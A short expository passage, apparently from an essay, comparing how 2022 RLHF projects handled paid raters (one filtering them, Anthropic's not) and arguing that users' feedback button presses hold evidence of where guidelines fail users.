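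AI companies have disagreed about how much to standardise even their paid raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. One filtered its raters, while the other, by Anthropic, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Users are more diverse still, and they know what they wanted from the answer. Discarding their button presses would remove the farewells and protests, but also some of the only evidence of where the guidelines fail the people they are meant to serve.
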